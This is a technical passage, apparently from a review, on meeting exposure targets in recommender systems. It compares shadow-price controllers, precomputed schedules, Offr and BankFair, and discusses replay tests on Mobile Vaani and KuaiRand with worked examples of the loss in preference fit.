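The expression in braces is called a Lagrangian, and λ is its multiplier. Once λ is fixed, each list contributes its own term, and the recommender can maximise each term separately. If relevance and exposure use the same position weights, it does this by adding λ to the relevance of every item in the category and sorting as usual. A single number therefore coordinates the whole month. (In FairCo's formula, λ was the gain. Here it is the boost itself, and γ will be the gain.)

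The right value of λ is the shadow price of the target, which is the relevance given up for the last unit of exposure moved to the category. In the two-day example, any λ between 0.1 and 0.7 gives the best schedule. With any such λ, B scores less than 0.9 on the first day and more than 0.9 on the second, so it gets all of the second day and none of the first. The range is this wide because the target happens to use up the second day exactly. The last unit of exposure moved to B reduces relevance by 0.1, but another unit would have to come from the first day and would reduce it by 0.7.

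This price can't exceed the penalty φ. If B's target were 75% of the total and φ were 0.3, the recommender would give B the second day and accept the remaining shortfall, because each further unit of exposure for B would reduce preference fit by more than 0.3. If the target were only 25%, the price would be exactly 0.1, and A and B would tie on the second day. The price alone can't settle a tie, so Brantley and colleagues let the recommender draw at random from a mixture of rankings. Allowing mixtures also makes it mathematically valid to set the price before choosing the rankings.

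### Three controllers

If the future were fully known, a computer could calculate the right price directly. Brantley and colleagues derive three controllers that work without that knowledge.

The myopic controller treats every list as if it were the last. At list t, it scales the target to tτ/T, the exposure due by then on a steady path, and applies the full penalty φ to any shortfall. This is too strict, because a shortfall on the first day does not matter if later lists make it up.

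The stationary controller learns the price as it goes. After each list it changes λ by a small step:

λ(t) = λ(t − 1) + γ · (τ/T − c(t))

The price rises if the category got less than its per-list share and falls if it got more. Starting from zero, these steps add up to λ(t) = γ · (tτ/T − s(t)), where s(t) is the exposure the category has had so far. The boost is therefore the gain γ multiplied by the deficit, kept between 0 and φ. This is proportional control, the principle behind FairCo, although FairCo measures the deficit relative to the best-served category and not to a steady path. The derivation shows that the proportional boost, which looks like a rule of thumb, is a way of searching for the shadow price. It works best if visitors' tastes follow the same distribution throughout the period, hence the name "stationary". (The published pseudocode for this controller subtracts the boost,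 but the derivation requires adding it.)

The predictive controller replaces the steady path with a forecast. It estimates how much exposure the category will get in the remaining lists, adds the exposure so far, and raises the price only if the sum falls short of the target:

λ(t) = λ(t − 1) + γ · (τ − s(t) − forecast of exposure still to come)

Brantley and colleagues make the forecast by resampling past visits, for instance drawing a Saturday evening's visits from earlier Saturday evenings. They then compute a good ranking policy for the resampled period and record how much exposure it gives the category after each point in the period. They repeat this for several resampled futures, keep a separate boost for each, and apply the average.

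The table shows how the controllers perform in the two-day example, with 100 lists per day, a target of 100 lists for B and a penalty of 1 per missing list. The stationary and predictive controllers use the simple updates above, and the predictive one has a correct forecast that B will get all its exposure on the second day.

| Method | B's lists, day 1 | B's lists, day 2 | Shortfall | Relevance lost |
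|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 50 | 50 | 0 | 22% |
| Stationary, gain 0.1 | 43 | 56 | 1 | 20% |
| Stationary, gain 0.01 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Predictive, gain 0.05 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Full knowledge | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5.6% |

With the higher gain, the stationary controller raises B's boost to 0.7 within 15 lists, and from then on it shows B in every second list of a day when hardly anyone wants it. With the lower gain, the boost stays under 0.7 all day, so B's deficit builds up until the second day, when showing B sacrifices little preference fit. But once the deficit has fallen to 10 lists, the low gain boosts B too little to close the rest. Any gain low enough to keep this controller from showing B on the first day leaves B at least seven lists short at the end.

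The myopic controller would find the best schedule if the penalty φ were 0.3 instead of 1, because any value between 0.1 and 0.7 happens to weigh the target correctly against preference fit. But φ is supposed to express how much the target matters to the operator, so an operator who sets it high because the target is important would get the 22% loss.

### Tests on videos, television and simulated demand

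Brantley and colleagues compared the controllers with an "oracle" that was given all future visits in advance and with a ranker with no exposure target. They varied the penalty from 0.01 to 100 and tuned the stationary and predictive controllers separately for each value. Both controllers used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size, instead of the fixed steps above.

The first dataset, KuaiRec, comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. It records how long 1,411 users watched each of 2,062 videos, so the researchers didn't have to guess how a user would respond to an unseen video. The researchers set exposure targets for two overlapping groups of two videos each, at 1.1 and 3 times the exposure the groups got without a target. As the penalty rose, all three controllers brought the shortfall close to zero, but the myopic one lost much more relevance. The stationary and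 predictive controllers did about equally well. Users arrived in no particular pattern, so the predictive controller could only forecast average exposure, which the stationary one already aims for.

The second dataset covers the hourly viewing habits of 13,000 people on 217 television channels. The goal was to double the exposure of one channel that people watch mostly late at night. The predictive controller did best because it could wait for the hours when viewers wanted the channel anyway. The test period had only 48 time slots, and the results were noisy, so the researchers reported the median of 20 runs when they studied the effect of the number of forecasts. With more than 20 forecasts, the predictive controller performed well on both datasets.

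A synthetic test isolates the effect of timing, using eight items, 400 time steps and four visible positions. Four items are always the most relevant, so without a target they take every visible position and the other four get no exposure. Of those other four, two are more relevant in the first half of the period and two in the second. The predictive controller boosted each pair in the half when it was more relevant, much as the oracle did. The myopic and stationary controllers tried to give both pairs steady exposure throughout, so they also showed each pair when it was less relevant. However, the predictive controller had a large advantage in this test because its forecasts came from the same relevance scores used for the evaluation.

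These experiments are good evidence that forecasts help when demand follows a regular pattern and add little when it doesn't. They are weaker evidence of how much forecasts would reduce the loss of preference fit on a real platform, because the targets covered one to three items rather than whole topics, and all the controllers had access to the relevance scores that the evaluation treated as true. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the use of demand forecasts in fair ranking as an extension of proportional control, and they call the field of possible designs largely unexplored.

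### Computing the whole schedule in advance

If the same request comes in many times and the relevance of the items doesn't change, a platform can work out the best mixture of rankings before the first user arrives. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau do this in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* by computing every Pareto-optimal compromise between exposure fairness and relevance, meaning every compromise where no other mixture is better on one without being worse on the other.

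Their method treats the average exposure of n items as a point in n-dimensional space. It finds all the best compromises between fairness and relevance by tracing a path that starts at the fair target and moves in the direction that raises relevance fastest. When the path reaches the edge of what mixtures of rankings can produce, it follows that edge to the preference-only ranking.

In the three-item example from the previous section, A is the most relevant item and C the least. The path starts at equal exposure, with 1.1 units of relevance per list. Exposure then shifts from C to A, with B's unchanged, until C is last in every list and relevance is 1.27. This point is the corner of the path, and the platform delivers it by showing A B C in seven lists out of nine and B A C in the other two. After the corner, exposure shifts from B to A until every list is in preference order, at 1.3.

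For a list of n items, any point on the path needs at most n different rankings. An older approach, which first computes how often each item should appear at each rank, can need up to (n − 1)² + 1. For 100 items, that is 9,802 rankings instead of 100. A smaller set is easier to deliver evenly. Kletti and colleagues also advise against drawing the rankings at random, because random draws often miss the planned proportions. Ten fair coin tosses, for example, give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, whereas turning the coin over after each round gives five every time. Their schedule extends this alternation to more than two rankings and unequal proportions, so the exposure stays close to the plan throughout the period.

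In *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model*, the same researchers drop the assumption that attention depends only on rank. In their model, a user who finds a satisfying item may stop reading, so an item gets less exposure below a very relevant item than below an irrelevant one. They tested the schedule on two public collections of search queries, with 1,000 rankings per query. It gave the best compromises between fairness and utility, as they had proved it would, but a simple controller did almost as well. The controller seemed to reach the exposure target sooner, possibly because it could choose any ranking at each step, while the schedule was limited to n rankings. On one of the collections, the schedule took about two seconds per query to prepare and 2 milliseconds to deliver all 1,000 rankings. The controller needed no preparation and took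 57 milliseconds to deliver them.

For a single query with fixed relevance, planning adds little except a guarantee and faster delivery. The method also assumes every request is the same, so it can't use the difference between Saturday and Tuesday.

### A fixed compromise with one sort per list

*Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob) takes a third approach, in which the operator writes down a single objective, such as average relevance minus β times a measure of exposure inequality. The algorithm, Offr, keeps running totals of past exposure. Before each list, it calculates how much the objective would gain from a little more exposure for each item and sorts the items by that gain. The extra computation is small compared with the sort that any recommender has to do, and for most objectives Offr stores about one number per user and one per item.

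Usunier and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Offr's result and the best possible value of the objective is at most a constant divided by √t, where t is the number of lists so far. Quadrupling the number of lists halves this bound. Because the weight on fairness, β, is fixed, Offr settles at a permanent compromise between relevance and equality, which FairCo can't do.

In a test with 15,000 users and 15,000 artists from the music service Last.fm, Offr produced lists of 40 artists. For roughly the first 15 million lists, it was closer to the best objective value than a method that recalculates all users' rankings together, given the same amount of computation. The other method eventually overtook it. One task was to give each artist equal exposure among men, women and users listed as "other". Over time, Offr got very close to equality with hardly any loss of relevance.

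With a high β, Offr met the exposure goal quickly, but user relevance started low and recovered over time. FairCo with a small gain started with high relevance and reduced the disparity slowly. Usunier and colleagues therefore tried a "pacing" version of Offr, in which β starts near zero and grows to its final value, and this kept relevance high from the beginning. This choice matters for a platform that restarts its count every month, because it would go through the early phase twelve times a year.

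Offr assumes that users arrive at random from an unchanging population with fixed preferences. It can learn which users lose least from seeing an item, but it can't delay the item until a day when users would lose less from seeing it.

### Busy and quiet days

Changes in traffic are another reason to move exposure between days. Suppose a platform promises a local broadcaster 100 appearances a day. On a day with 10,000 places to fill, the promise takes up 1% of them, but on a day with 1,000 it takes up 10%, and the recommender has fewer chances to find users who like the broadcaster. This problem affects floors set as a number of appearances, but not floors set as a percentage of each day's exposure, which shrink with traffic.

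Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteeing Accuracy and Fairness under Fluctuating User Traffic*, simulated a fixed daily minimum of exposure for every content provider on Kuaishou data and found that users got the worst recommendations on days with few visitors. They also argue that the expected loss in recommendation quality is inversely proportional to traffic, so halving traffic would double it. Their proof relies on a rough approximation of how often the minimum conflicts with users' preferences, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact ratio.

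Their method, BankFair, borrows a rule for dividing a bankrupt person's estate among creditors. Here the "estate" is the exposure that the platform still owes a provider, and the "creditors" are the remaining days. Each day has a claim in proportion to its forecast traffic. BankFair divides the exposure by the Talmud rule, which has two cases:

- If the exposure owed is at most half of all claims, every day gets the same amount, except that no day gets more than half its claim.
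- If it is more than half, every day falls short of its claim by the same amount, except that no day gets less than half its claim.

For example, suppose a quiet, a medium and a busy day have claims of 100, 200 and 300, and a provider is owed 400 appearances. The second case applies because 400 is more than half of the total claims of 600. The quiet day gets 50 appearances, the medium day 125 and the busy day 225. Dividing the 400 in proportion to traffic would give 67, 133 and 200, so the Talmud rule shifts some of the burden from the quiet day to the busy one.

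The rule can also do the reverse. If the provider were owed only 100 appearances, each day would get 33, and the quiet day would carry twice its proportional share. The outcome therefore depends as much on the size of the claims as on the rule. Ye and colleagues set total claims at between one and two times the average exposure owed to a provider. If all providers have the same floor, this range always leads to the second case, and at either end of it the result matches a proportional split.

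BankFair repeats the calculation each morning with a new traffic forecast, so the exposure owed to a provider includes whatever it missed the day before. During the day, it gives each provider a shadow price and adjusts that price after every user, much as the stationary controller does.

In a test on Kuaishou data with 174 providers and a floor of 1,000 appearances each over about two weeks, BankFair met every provider's floor. With relevance scores from one model, NDCG averaged 99.6% of the preference-only level, and 0.2% of users got a list below 95% of that level. With scores from another model, the average was 98.1%, and 12% of users fell below 95%. A version that divided each floor in proportion to forecast traffic averaged 97.6% and 96.5% with the same two models, with 6% and 19% of users below 95%. Most of the benefit thus comes from adapting to traffic at all, and the bankruptcy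 rule adds a smaller improvement.

BankFair bases its daily plan only on how many users it expects, without accounting for changes in what they want. In the two-day example, traffic is the same on both days, so BankFair would split B's exposure evenly between them and lose the full 22%. A platform where both traffic and user preferences vary would need to forecast relevance as well as traffic.

### Wrong forecasts and unpaid deficits

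A plan that saves exposure for later depends on an accurate forecast. In the two-day example, if the forecast reverses the days and B is actually relevant on the first day but not the second, waiting loses 39% of relevance. An even split loses 22% whichever day is better for B.

A wrong traffic forecast can make the target impossible to reach. For example, if all 100 lists on the first day go to A and the second day has only 50 lists instead of the expected 100, B gets at most a third of total exposure instead of half. Splitting each day's lists evenly would have given B half regardless of traffic.

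Brantley and colleagues tested one kind of bad forecast on Last.fm data. Listeners in the first half of the period came from one group, and those in the second half had different tastes. The predictive controller performed worse when its training data was shuffled, which prevented it from learning about this change, than when the data was in order. Ye and colleagues varied how much traffic fluctuated and found that BankFair performed well even with large swings, but they didn't test the effect of forecasting errors separately.

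A platform can guard against unexpectedly low traffic later by providing some of the exposure early. If B gets 20 lists on the first day, it can still reach half of all exposure when traffic on the second day is up to 40% lower than on the first. If traffic turns out as expected, providing this exposure early raises the loss of relevance from 5.6% to 12.2%, still well below the loss from an even split.

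Research on advertising budgets suggests that no method can remove this kind of risk. Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, consider a buyer with a fixed budget who knows only the minimum and maximum number of opportunities to spend it. They prove that as this range widens, the fraction of the best possible result that any method can guarantee shrinks, even if all the opportunities are identical and the buyer knows what they look like. Planning for one assumed number can do much worse than the best method. Their own algorithm varies the spending rate over time and lets the buyer choose how much to trust a forecast. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to an exposure floor, which is a minimum rather than a limit on spending, but the floor involves a similar choice between acting now and waiting for an opportunity that may not come.

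A platform can also forecast the price instead of the traffic. *Best of Many in Both Worlds* (2024), which also studies how to allocate limited resources, starts from a predicted price and corrects it as requests arrive. The full method is designed to work without knowing how good the prediction is. In the two-day example, a platform that had learned from earlier weeks to boost B by 0.3 would find the best schedule without knowing which day was better, because the boost is enough only on the day when B is relevant. But if B's relevance peaked at 0.5, the same boost would give it no exposure, so the platform would still have to adjust the price along the way.

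Even a good plan can end with a deficit, and the operator should decide beforehand how to handle it. In Brantley and colleagues' formula, a shortfall lowers the controller's score by φ per unit but does not compensate the category. If the count restarts at zero, the category never gets the exposure it missed. If the deficit carries over, next month's users get the less relevant lists, and the deficit grows every month if the target was never achievable. Carrying over also only helps if later exposure is worth as much as the exposure the category missed. Later exposure is worth nothing for a small party's policies before an election or a concert on the last day of the month, so such content needs its share early, even when waiting seems to fit users' preferences better.

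## What did exposure policies do in tests on real usage logs?

At least two studies have set exposure targets for whole categories of content and tested them with records from a working service. Muskaan and colleagues replayed calls to Mobile Vaani, the phone service in rural India, while Chinta and colleagues used clicks on short videos to build simulated lists. Both brought the categories close to equal shares of exposure, but this required moving far more exposure on Mobile Vaani than in the short-video lists. Users could not react to the new lists in either study.

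### A month of phone calls, replayed

The Mobile Vaani logs cover more than 2 million calls from roughly 30,000 callers in one district over about 18 months. To infer preferences, Muskaan and colleagues counted a like, a forward, a comment or listening to more than 45% of an item as a positive reaction, and skipping or hanging up before that point as a negative one. They kept only callers who seemed to choose what they heard, meaning those who had called more than seven times, pressed a key at least once every four minutes or so, and had listening habits that differed from the average. That left 2,078 people, about 7% of callers, whom they sorted into five groups by taste.

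For each group, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which items the group would like. The classifier used the item's category, a quality rating from 1 to 5 by the service's moderators, and the similarity between the group's tastes and those of the person who recorded the item. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 75% across groups, so the researchers tested their ranking policies only on the two groups with the most accurate predictions (74% and 75%).

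The project's research team had divided the test topic, dietary variety for mothers, into five categories. For each hour of the topic's programming, the simulation gave the people who had actually called a new list of ten items. The horizon was 100 hours, and the floor, when used, was 5% per category. The table gives the Gini coefficient of exposure across the five categories and the range of shares the largest category could have had, derived from the usual Gini formula.

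| Policy | Gini coefficient | Largest category's possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | 0.756 | 89–96% |
| Preference only | 0.645 | 61–85% |
| Random selection | 0.500 | 42–70% |
| 5% floor, equal quotas for items | 0.279 | 28–48% |
| 5% floor, quotas by rating | 0.328 | 30–53% |
| Equal exposure, equal quotas for items | 0.061 | 22–26% |
| Equal exposure, quotas by rating | 0.061 | 22–26% |

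The coefficient can't exceed 0.8 with five categories, so the human editors had given one category nearly all the exposure. They may have had good reasons, and they clearly favoured items with the top rating. The comparison is slightly uneven because the manual editing figure comes from what callers actually heard, while the others depend on simulated listening. Random selection scores 0.500 because it favours categories with many items, and some categories had many more items than others.

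Individual lists became more varied too. Muskaan and colleagues measured the concentration of each list with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. All four exposure policies produced less concentrated lists than random selection did, while manual editing and preference-only ranking produced more concentrated ones.

The two floor policies had the smallest normalised root-mean-square deviation from the preference-only ranking in both groups of callers. Equal exposure had the largest, above even that of choosing items at random.

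### How much did the 5% floor do?

In these results, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.645 to 0.279 when each category was guaranteed 5% of exposure, a much larger drop than the floor itself requires. Shares of 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5% would also meet the floor, and their Gini coefficient is 0.6.

On its own, a floor that raised the preference-only shares to at least 5% could have lowered the coefficient from 0.645 to about 0.47 at most. This best case assumes that three of the five categories start with no exposure and that the largest category gives up all the exposure they need to reach the floor. The rest of the fall must have come from other parts of the system.

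Much of it probably came from the item quotas. The system gives every approved item the same quota unless the floor applies, so a category's share depends on how many approved items it has, and a category that callers slightly prefer no longer fills the top of every list. Quotas can't fully explain it either, since random selection also spreads exposure evenly across items and scores 0.500. Adding a 5% floor to shares that uneven would bring the coefficient to 0.36 at best. Perhaps the classifier approved a more balanced mix of items than the full stock contained. The caps on each category within a list may also have contributed, because in a list of ten, a category with a 5% target has a cap of half an item, which is rounded up to one.

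The two floor policies differ only in how they set item quotas, yet their coefficients are 0.279 and 0.328. This also suggests that the floor did not determine the balance between categories. If it had, changing the item quotas would have made no difference, as was the case under equal exposure.

Muskaan and colleagues didn't isolate the floor's effect by running the same system without it. Their experiment is good evidence that the full system evens out exposure while staying fairly close to the preference-only ranking. Adding only a 5% floor to an ordinary preference ranking should have a much smaller effect.

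### Which items gain within a category?

Dividing exposure equally among categories can leave individual items with very unequal exposure. Suppose a classifier approves 100 items, in categories of 50, 30, 12, 6 and 2. If every item gets the same exposure, the Gini coefficient across categories is 0.48, similar to that of random selection on Mobile Vaani. The table shows the exposure of an item in each category, as a multiple of the average item's exposure, when items get equal exposure and when categories do.

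| Items in the category | Equal exposure | 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 |

Under equal exposure, an item in the smallest category gets 25 times as much exposure as one in the largest. The floor increases exposure only for the two items in the smallest category and reduces it by about 3% for every other item. It barely changes the balance between categories, with a Gini coefficient of 0.44.

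Muskaan and colleagues report something similar on Mobile Vaani, where some categories had only a few items, with low ratings, and equal exposure gave these items much more attention than was desirable. Setting quotas by rating shifted exposure towards better-rated items overall. It couldn't solve this problem, because a category whose items all have low ratings still receives its full fifth of the total exposure, all of which goes to those items.

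A few heavily promoted items may also explain why equal exposure departed further from preferences than random selection did. The deviation measure squares each item's change, so large changes dominate it. If the preference-only ranking in the example had given all 100 items the same exposure, the normalised deviation would be 0.21 under the floor and 1.49 under equal exposure. The two items in the smallest category would account for 73% of the squared total under equal exposure. The Mobile Vaani result therefore doesn't mean that callers would have liked random lists better. A platform could reduce the problem by limiting how far an item's quota may exceed the average, but a category with few items would then stay below its target until more arrived.

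When items belong to several categories at once, the highest-scoring selection that meets every category's quota can leave out the best items in some categories. This doesn't happen when each item belongs to only one category, because the ranking with the highest total score then always takes the best items from each. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) give the example of a four-person committee that must have two men, two women and at least one member from each of three ethnic groups. The candidates' scores run from 83 to 99. The committee with the highest total, 373, includes the two best men but passes over the two best women, who score 96 and 95, for women who score 90 and 86. It also leaves out the best Black and the best Asian candidates. A committee with a total of 372 would include the best man, the best woman and the best Black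 candidate. The same could happen on a news site with separate targets for topics and types of source, where the best local article might lose its place because it is about the wrong topic.

Exposure can also stay uneven within a group that meets its target, as it did for job seekers ranked in an experiment from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018).

### Whose preferences did the calls record?

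The 2,078 callers in the Mobile Vaani experiment were unusual because the researchers selected them for making active choices. Muskaan and colleagues note that many callers, especially the rural women the project mainly wanted to reach, just listened to whatever was playing. Those women may have kept listening because they were interested or because they had little practice with the keypad. The preference-only ranking therefore reflects the tastes of the most confident phone users.

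The health project's logs leave out people who never listened, and no exposure policy can help a category reach them. *Key learnings from an outcome and embedded process evaluation*, by Irani, Verma and colleagues, gives an idea of who they are. It covers what appears to be the same deployment, in the Nalanda district of Bihar, and draws on 2.6 million call records and a survey of women with young children whose households belonged to local savings groups. Two of its authors worked for Gram Vaani, the developer of Mobile Vaani, and one of them, Aaditeshwar Seth, also co-wrote the replay study. Only 17% of the women surveyed in the programme area at the end of the study could recall listening to Mobile Vaani. In interviews, women who knew of the service mentioned a lack of time, calls at inconvenient moments, and unease about long phone calls in front of male relatives. Some older and less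 educated women also found the studio recordings hard to follow.

A weakness of replaying calls, as the same evaluation did, is that a new list can't change how long anyone stays on the line. When the system phoned people unprompted, a quarter of the calls ended within 30 seconds of being answered. In a live test, an unpopular item at the top of the list could make more people hang up, which would reduce the exposure of everything below it.

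### FARE and the video logs

Chinta and colleagues tested their system, FARE, on artificial click-rate estimates and on data from the video app Kuaishou. The app collected this data in April and May 2022, as Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *KuaiRand*. It sometimes replaced a video in the recommended list of a user in the experiment with a random one from a pool of 7,583, without telling the user. After filtering, the data contains about 1.19 million such replacements for 27,285 users. Because the app chose these videos at random, users' reactions to them are free of the recommender's bias towards videos it predicted they would like.

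Chinta and colleagues kept only the random videos from the five most common categories. They trained a neural network to predict, from 76 facts about a user, what fraction of the videos in each category the user would click on that day. They simulated one list per day for each of 8,614 users over the last four days of the data. Every list contained all five categories, one per position, and each category was supposed to get the top position 20% of the time.

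Kuaishou users saw single random videos in an otherwise ordinary feed, never a list like this. *When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit of the same data, points out that the randomisation took place within lists, not between groups of users. The audit also simulates how a category's average can depend on which users see it, how much they like the category, and how good the videos are. Video quality matters for FARE because a real recommender would represent each category by the video that suits the user best, while the network learned from videos drawn at random. The gaps between categories could therefore be larger or smaller in a real feed.

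### Adjusting most where the prediction is least certain

FARE's main version is a proportional controller like FairCo, with two extra terms. For each category i it computes

adjusted score(i) = μ(i) + α · d(i) · σ(i) / ρ

where μ is the predicted click rate, d is the target share minus the share so far, σ is the standard deviation that expresses the network's uncertainty about its prediction, ρ is the time left in the period, and α is the gain. A category that is ahead of its target has a negative d and loses points. The random draws that determine the ranking then centre on the adjusted scores, with standard deviation σ.

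Suppose the gain is 2, a category is 5 percentage points behind, and half the period remains. If σ is 0.6, the category's score rises by 2 × 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.12. If σ is 0.2, it rises by 0.04. This calculation treats ρ as the fraction of the period remaining. The published formula uses the number of lists left, but dividing by tens of thousands of lists would make the boost negligible until almost the end, so the code presumably uses a fraction.

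Chinta and colleagues argue that changing an uncertain prediction lowers the expected click rate less, because the model has weaker evidence for it. This is true if the model tends to overrate whatever it puts first, which can easily happen with noisy predictions. If predictions are right on average, putting category B above category A lowers the expected click rate by the difference between their predictions, however uncertain these are. Multiplying by σ also makes sense because an uncertain category's random draws vary more, so it needs a bigger boost for the same change in its chance of coming first.

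The best evidence for using uncertainty comes from a different task. In *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023) reordered web search results for 215 gender-neutral queries so that pages without gender stereotypes ranked higher. Their method moves each page's score by a multiple of that score's uncertainty. Using individual uncertainties gave a better compromise between fairness and relevance in the top 100 results than using their average for every page. The improvement was less visible in the top ten, possibly because the pages there had similar uncertainties.

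FARE ranks only five categories, and in its simulated data their typical standard deviations range from 0.59 to 0.71. Because these vary so little, a single constant in their place might have worked about as well. Chinta and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

### FARE's results

They also trained two neural networks to choose the adjustments. One learned through an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the network and moves it towards those that work better. The other used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Both received a penalty for missing the exposure targets and another for losing predicted clicks.

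In the table, "deviation" is the sum of the absolute gaps between each category's share of the top position and its 20% target. "Loss" is the estimated fall in position-weighted click rate.

| Method | Simulated data: deviation | Simulated data: loss | KuaiRand: deviation | KuaiRand: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.247 | 0% | 0.122 | 0% |
| Controller | 0.024 | 2.64% | 0.010 | 0.19% |
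| Evolution strategy | 0.034 | 2.79% | 0.099 | 0.06% |
| PPO | 0.155 | 1.50% | 0.089 | 0.10% |

On KuaiRand, the five categories' uncorrected shares of the top position ranged from 15.1% to 23.4%, and the controller brought them all to between 19.7% and 20.3%. The evolution strategy nearly matched the controller on the simulated data but removed only 19% of the deviation on KuaiRand, where PPO did somewhat better. Chinta and colleagues suspect that PPO performs poorly because one list hardly changes the running total, so the network can't learn which of its decisions helped. For a single exposure target, the controller's simple formula was clearly the best of the three methods.

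With unequal targets of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, the controller removed 79% of the deviation in the simulated data and 83% on KuaiRand. In the simulated data, the least popular category had the highest target, and the controller's loss doubled to 5.3%. The controller also became less accurate with more categories. In simulated data with equal targets, it removed 94% of the deviation for three categories and 77% for ten.

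The uncorrected deviation depends heavily on how exposure is counted. With logarithmic position weights instead of the top position alone, it was 0.030 on KuaiRand, a quarter of the figure in the table. Since every list contains all five categories, a category that misses the top position still gets some exposure further down. The controller halved the 0.030 deviation.

### Why was the loss on KuaiRand so small?

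In Chinta and colleagues' test on KuaiRand, the controller's lists differed from the uncorrected ones about as much as two random orders of five categories would. The top category differed in 79.8% of cases, compared with 80% expected by chance, and 49.7% of pairs were in a different order, compared with about half by chance. A loss of 0.19% suggests that equal exposure barely reduces preference fit, but these figures point to a less encouraging explanation.

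The main cause of this is that each method draws its own random scores. The correction only had to move about 6% of the top positions, too few to explain most of the effect. On the simulated data, a simpler rule that kept the uncorrected ranking and demoted categories over their quota changed the top category in only 23% of lists. The uncorrected KuaiRand lists were therefore close to random orderings, so they had little preference fit for a policy to reduce.

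The loss figure also excludes any preference fit lost to the randomness itself, because the baseline lists are random too. Chinta and colleagues report no KuaiRand results for simpler rules, such as always promoting the category furthest behind, so it is unclear whether the controller lost less preference fit than those rules would have on this data. The averages could also hide a small group of users who bear most of the loss, as the researchers point out.

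### What can the two studies show together?

The uncorrected KuaiRand shares have a Gini coefficient of about 0.08, which the controller reduced to 0.006. On Mobile Vaani, equal exposure reduced the coefficient from 0.645 to 0.061. Exposure on KuaiRand was therefore about as even before correction as exposure on Mobile Vaani was after it. Equal exposure on Mobile Vaani took at least 35 percentage points of all exposure away from the largest category, so FARE's small loss is weak evidence of how large the loss would be with such a shift.

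The Mobile Vaani test is more informative about individual items, because each list held only ten items and the categories differed in size. But it measured how far exposure shifted, not how much less callers would have enjoyed the resulting lists. FARE estimates a loss in clicks, but it treats each category as a single unit, so it can't detect whether a few weak videos receive most of a category's exposure.

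Both the Mobile Vaani replay and the FARE simulation also assume that users' behaviour and the model's predictions stay the same after the lists change. The replay keeps the original callers, and FARE's click predictions don't depend on what a user has already seen. Neither could have detected the kind of effects found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a live platform, where changes to users' feeds persisted and spread across 38 content categories. The share of celebrity content in recommendations rose by 1.1% to 1.7%, in relative terms, for users who had started with a moderate amount of it, and hardly changed for those who had started with the most.

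## What determines how much preference fit is lost?

Equal exposure reduced predicted clicks by 0.2% on KuaiRand but reduced relevance by 15% in the six-list example with categories A, B and C. The loss depends on how much exposure the policy has to move and how much users prefer the items they lose to the items they get instead.

Ye and colleagues prove that a minimum-exposure policy reduces relevance if and only if the preference-only lists fall short of the floor (exact ties aside). As the floor rises above what those lists provide, a platform that wants to keep its lists as relevant as possible first swaps items that a user likes almost equally. As those swaps run out, it has to make ones that lose more relevance. The loss therefore grows slowly at first and then faster, and its slope at any floor is the shadow price. Planning over the whole period reduces the loss by giving the platform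 more low-loss swaps to choose from, but it still grows in the same pattern.

The relevance lost per added point of exposure can't fall as the floor rises, because a platform can alternate between sets of lists. Suppose one set gives a category 10% of exposure and loses 2 points of relevance, while another gives it 30% and loses 10 points. Using each set half the time gives the category 20% and loses 6 points, so the best way of reaching 20% loses at most 6 points.

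This only works if the platform can mix different lists, which it can do over a long horizon but not within a single list. In an example from *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi, 2022), a platform ranks four items, and item 3 must get at least 0.7 units of exposure. The four ranks provide 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 units. The best ranking scores 12 points and puts item 3 in third place. Only first place provides enough exposure to meet the floor, and the best ranking with item 3 there scores 10. If every list has to meet the floor, each one loses 2 points. If the lists only have to meet it on average, the platform can put item 3 first in two lists out of five and third in the rest, for an average loss of 0.8 points. The shadow price is 4 points per unit of exposure, since moving item 3 from third place to first adds half a unit and lowers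 the score by 2 points.

### Three creators and 210 users

De Pasquale and colleagues study when creators leave a platform, using an example small enough to solve by hand. The example also helps trace where a loss in preference fit comes from. Three groups of users get one recommendation each, from one of three creators. The table shows how relevant each creator is to each group.

| User group | Number of users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
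|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The preference-only ranking recommends creator 1 to groups 1 and 2, and creator 2 to group 3. Every user sees a creator with relevance 0.9, for a total of 189. Creator 1 gets 95.2% of exposure, creator 2 gets 4.8% and creator 3 gets none.

Now suppose that each creator must get at least 10% of exposure, or 21 recommendations. Creator 2 is 11 short. Switching users in group 2 loses the least relevance, at 0.5 points per switch, or 5.5 points in total. Creator 3 needs all 21. Taking them from creator 1 loses 0.9 points each, or 18.9 points in total. Group 3 likes creator 3 a little, but every switch there would take a recommendation away from creator 2, which the platform would have to replace in group 2, for a combined loss of 1.3 points. Total relevance therefore falls by 24.4 points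 (13%) to 164.6.

More than three quarters of this loss comes from showing creator 3, whom nobody prefers and 200 of the 210 users don't want at all. A 10% floor for creator 2 alone would reduce the total by 5.5 points, or 2.9%. Under equal exposure, each creator gets 70 recommendations. The 60 extra recommendations for creator 2 lose 30 points and the 70 for creator 3 lose 63, which leaves 96 of the original 189 points, a loss of 49%.

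The next table traces the whole cost curve for a floor that applies only to creator 2.

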